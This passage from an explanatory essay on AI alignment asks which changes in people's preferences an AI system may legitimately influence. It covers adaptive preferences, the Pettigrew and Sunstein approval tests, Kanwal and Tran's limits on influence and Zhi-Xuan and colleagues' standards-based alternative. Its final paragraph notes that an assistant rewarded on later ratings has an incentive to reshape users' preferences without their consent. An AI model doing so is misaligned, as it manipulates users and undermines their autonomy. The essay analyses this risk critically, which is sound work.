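A later preference can also mislead when nobody has added anything to the food. If a system served someone only bread for years, they might become content with it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Jon Elster discussed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the related point that preferences adapt to what is available, which matters most when people live in oppressive conditions.

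If people can be content because they have few options, their satisfaction does not prove that a system serves them well. Comparing users with how they would have been without the system is not always right either. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, because intervening may then protect their agency.

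This argument is dangerous because anyone can use it to dismiss a preference they dislike. Adapting is also often sensible. Someone who develops a milk allergy and learns to enjoy other food is better off for it. The bread eater's contentment seems suspect mainly because the system could have offered more and didn't. A developer could test that contentment by offering other food and giving the person time to get used to it, which respects the person's judgment more than declaring it mistaken.

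### Tests of legitimate change

Some philosophers look for a preference with more authority than the earlier or later one, such as what a person would endorse after careful reflection. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This would be a form of privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such an ideal state and report back, so a developer would have to guess, partly from their own values.

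A more modest version is to judge answers by how carefully people actually thought. Keswani and colleagues, who studied the kidney choices, suggest that an AI system should follow later answers that reflect better-formed views. If someone has started ignoring some of the facts, one could argue for keeping to the answers they gave when they weighed all the facts. Either way, the developer has to know why the answers changed.

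Other tests depend on whether people approve of the change itself. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people consider themselves better off afterwards. The snack passes this test because the people who eat it end up valuing it at 60 and bread at 20. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can itself cause people to approve of it, and proposed that people should approve both before and after.

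Judged by first tastes alone, the dish would fail Pettigrew's test along with the snack, since a beginner values it at −40. But he lets people give some weight to the tastes they hold at other times. If a beginner gives weight w to their present tastes and the rest to their later ones, the dish is worth:

−40w + 60(1 − w) = 60 − 100w

This is more than bread's 20 whenever w is below 0.4. The same beginner might give no weight to a taste that an additive would create. The snack would then be worth −40 and fail the test. The test can distinguish the two cases only because people report how they regard the change as well as how they rate the food. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to choose such weights in practice, and point out that people who revised them at every step could end up with inconsistent plans.

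It may be better to judge how the change came about. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on this problem, that values are malleable. A later essay in the series suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directed it and the more able they were to slow it, stop it or change course. The change in someone who decides to keep trying the fermented dish easily meets this standard, while the change in someone who gets hooked on the snack without knowing about the additive does not. There are exceptions, since people sometimes deliberately give up the ability to turn back, as Alice did. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

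Kanwal and Tran build on Carroll and colleagues' work. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence preferences, so developers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose five limits, some of which would distinguish the dish from the snack better than others.

| Limit | What the system must avoid | Does it separate the dish from the snack? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Setting people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments | Yes, if snack eaters wish they could quit |
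| Reflective endorsement | Outcomes that people reject by their final preferences | No, if the habit makes them approve |
| Bounded influence | Moving preferences too far or too fast from a baseline | No, because both ratings rise by 5 points |
| Epistemic integrity | Making people's factual beliefs less accurate | Yes, if the maker misleads them about the additive |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off people's options when it is unsure what they want | Yes, if the habit is hard to break |

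Applying any of the three limits that can separate the cases requires information that ratings don't contain, such as what people believe and whether they can stop.

The formula for bounded influence also has problems. At each step, it measures the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. It caps both the total of these distances and the distance at any single step. Kanwal and Tran intend the second cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far preferences can move from the baseline. A cap of 5 points would allow the taste for the dish to change overnight, while a cap of 4 would prevent the full change even over 20 years. Because the formula compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to raise or lower someone's liking by 5 points could also register as having no influence.

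Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and ran no experiments. They leave developers to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the size of each limit, and the outcome in most difficult cases would depend on those choices.

### Serving a standard instead of a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a system that treats preferences as basic has no way to choose between an old one and a new one. Averaging the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves requires weights that are hard to justify, and it treats one person as several.

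They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role. A good general-purpose assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps them understand the options without choosing for them. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and it considers other people's interests. With the 20 meals, it might mention that people often come to like the dish after about five tries and ask whether the person wants to find out if they would too. With the snack, it would tell them about the additive first. It can do both without deciding whether the person's earlier or later tastes are the true ones.

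This is closer to current practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are usually applying a standard rather than reporting what they would enjoy as users. On this view, it is less troubling that annotators follow a company's instructions, but who writes those instructions matters much more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal still requires someone to decide which changes in values are legitimate. They say that a good assistant lets values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, and they want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for what is acceptable. The snack's maker would presumably want to take part. The people negotiating would also have changeable preferences, some of them shaped by the products under discussion.

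Preferences still matter under the proposal, because an assistant has to know what each user likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a preference-based score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. An assistant that orders one lunch can go by what the person wants today, but one that plans their meals for months can change what they will want. If its developer rewards it for the person's later ratings, it has an incentive to change their preferences whether or not they agreed to it.
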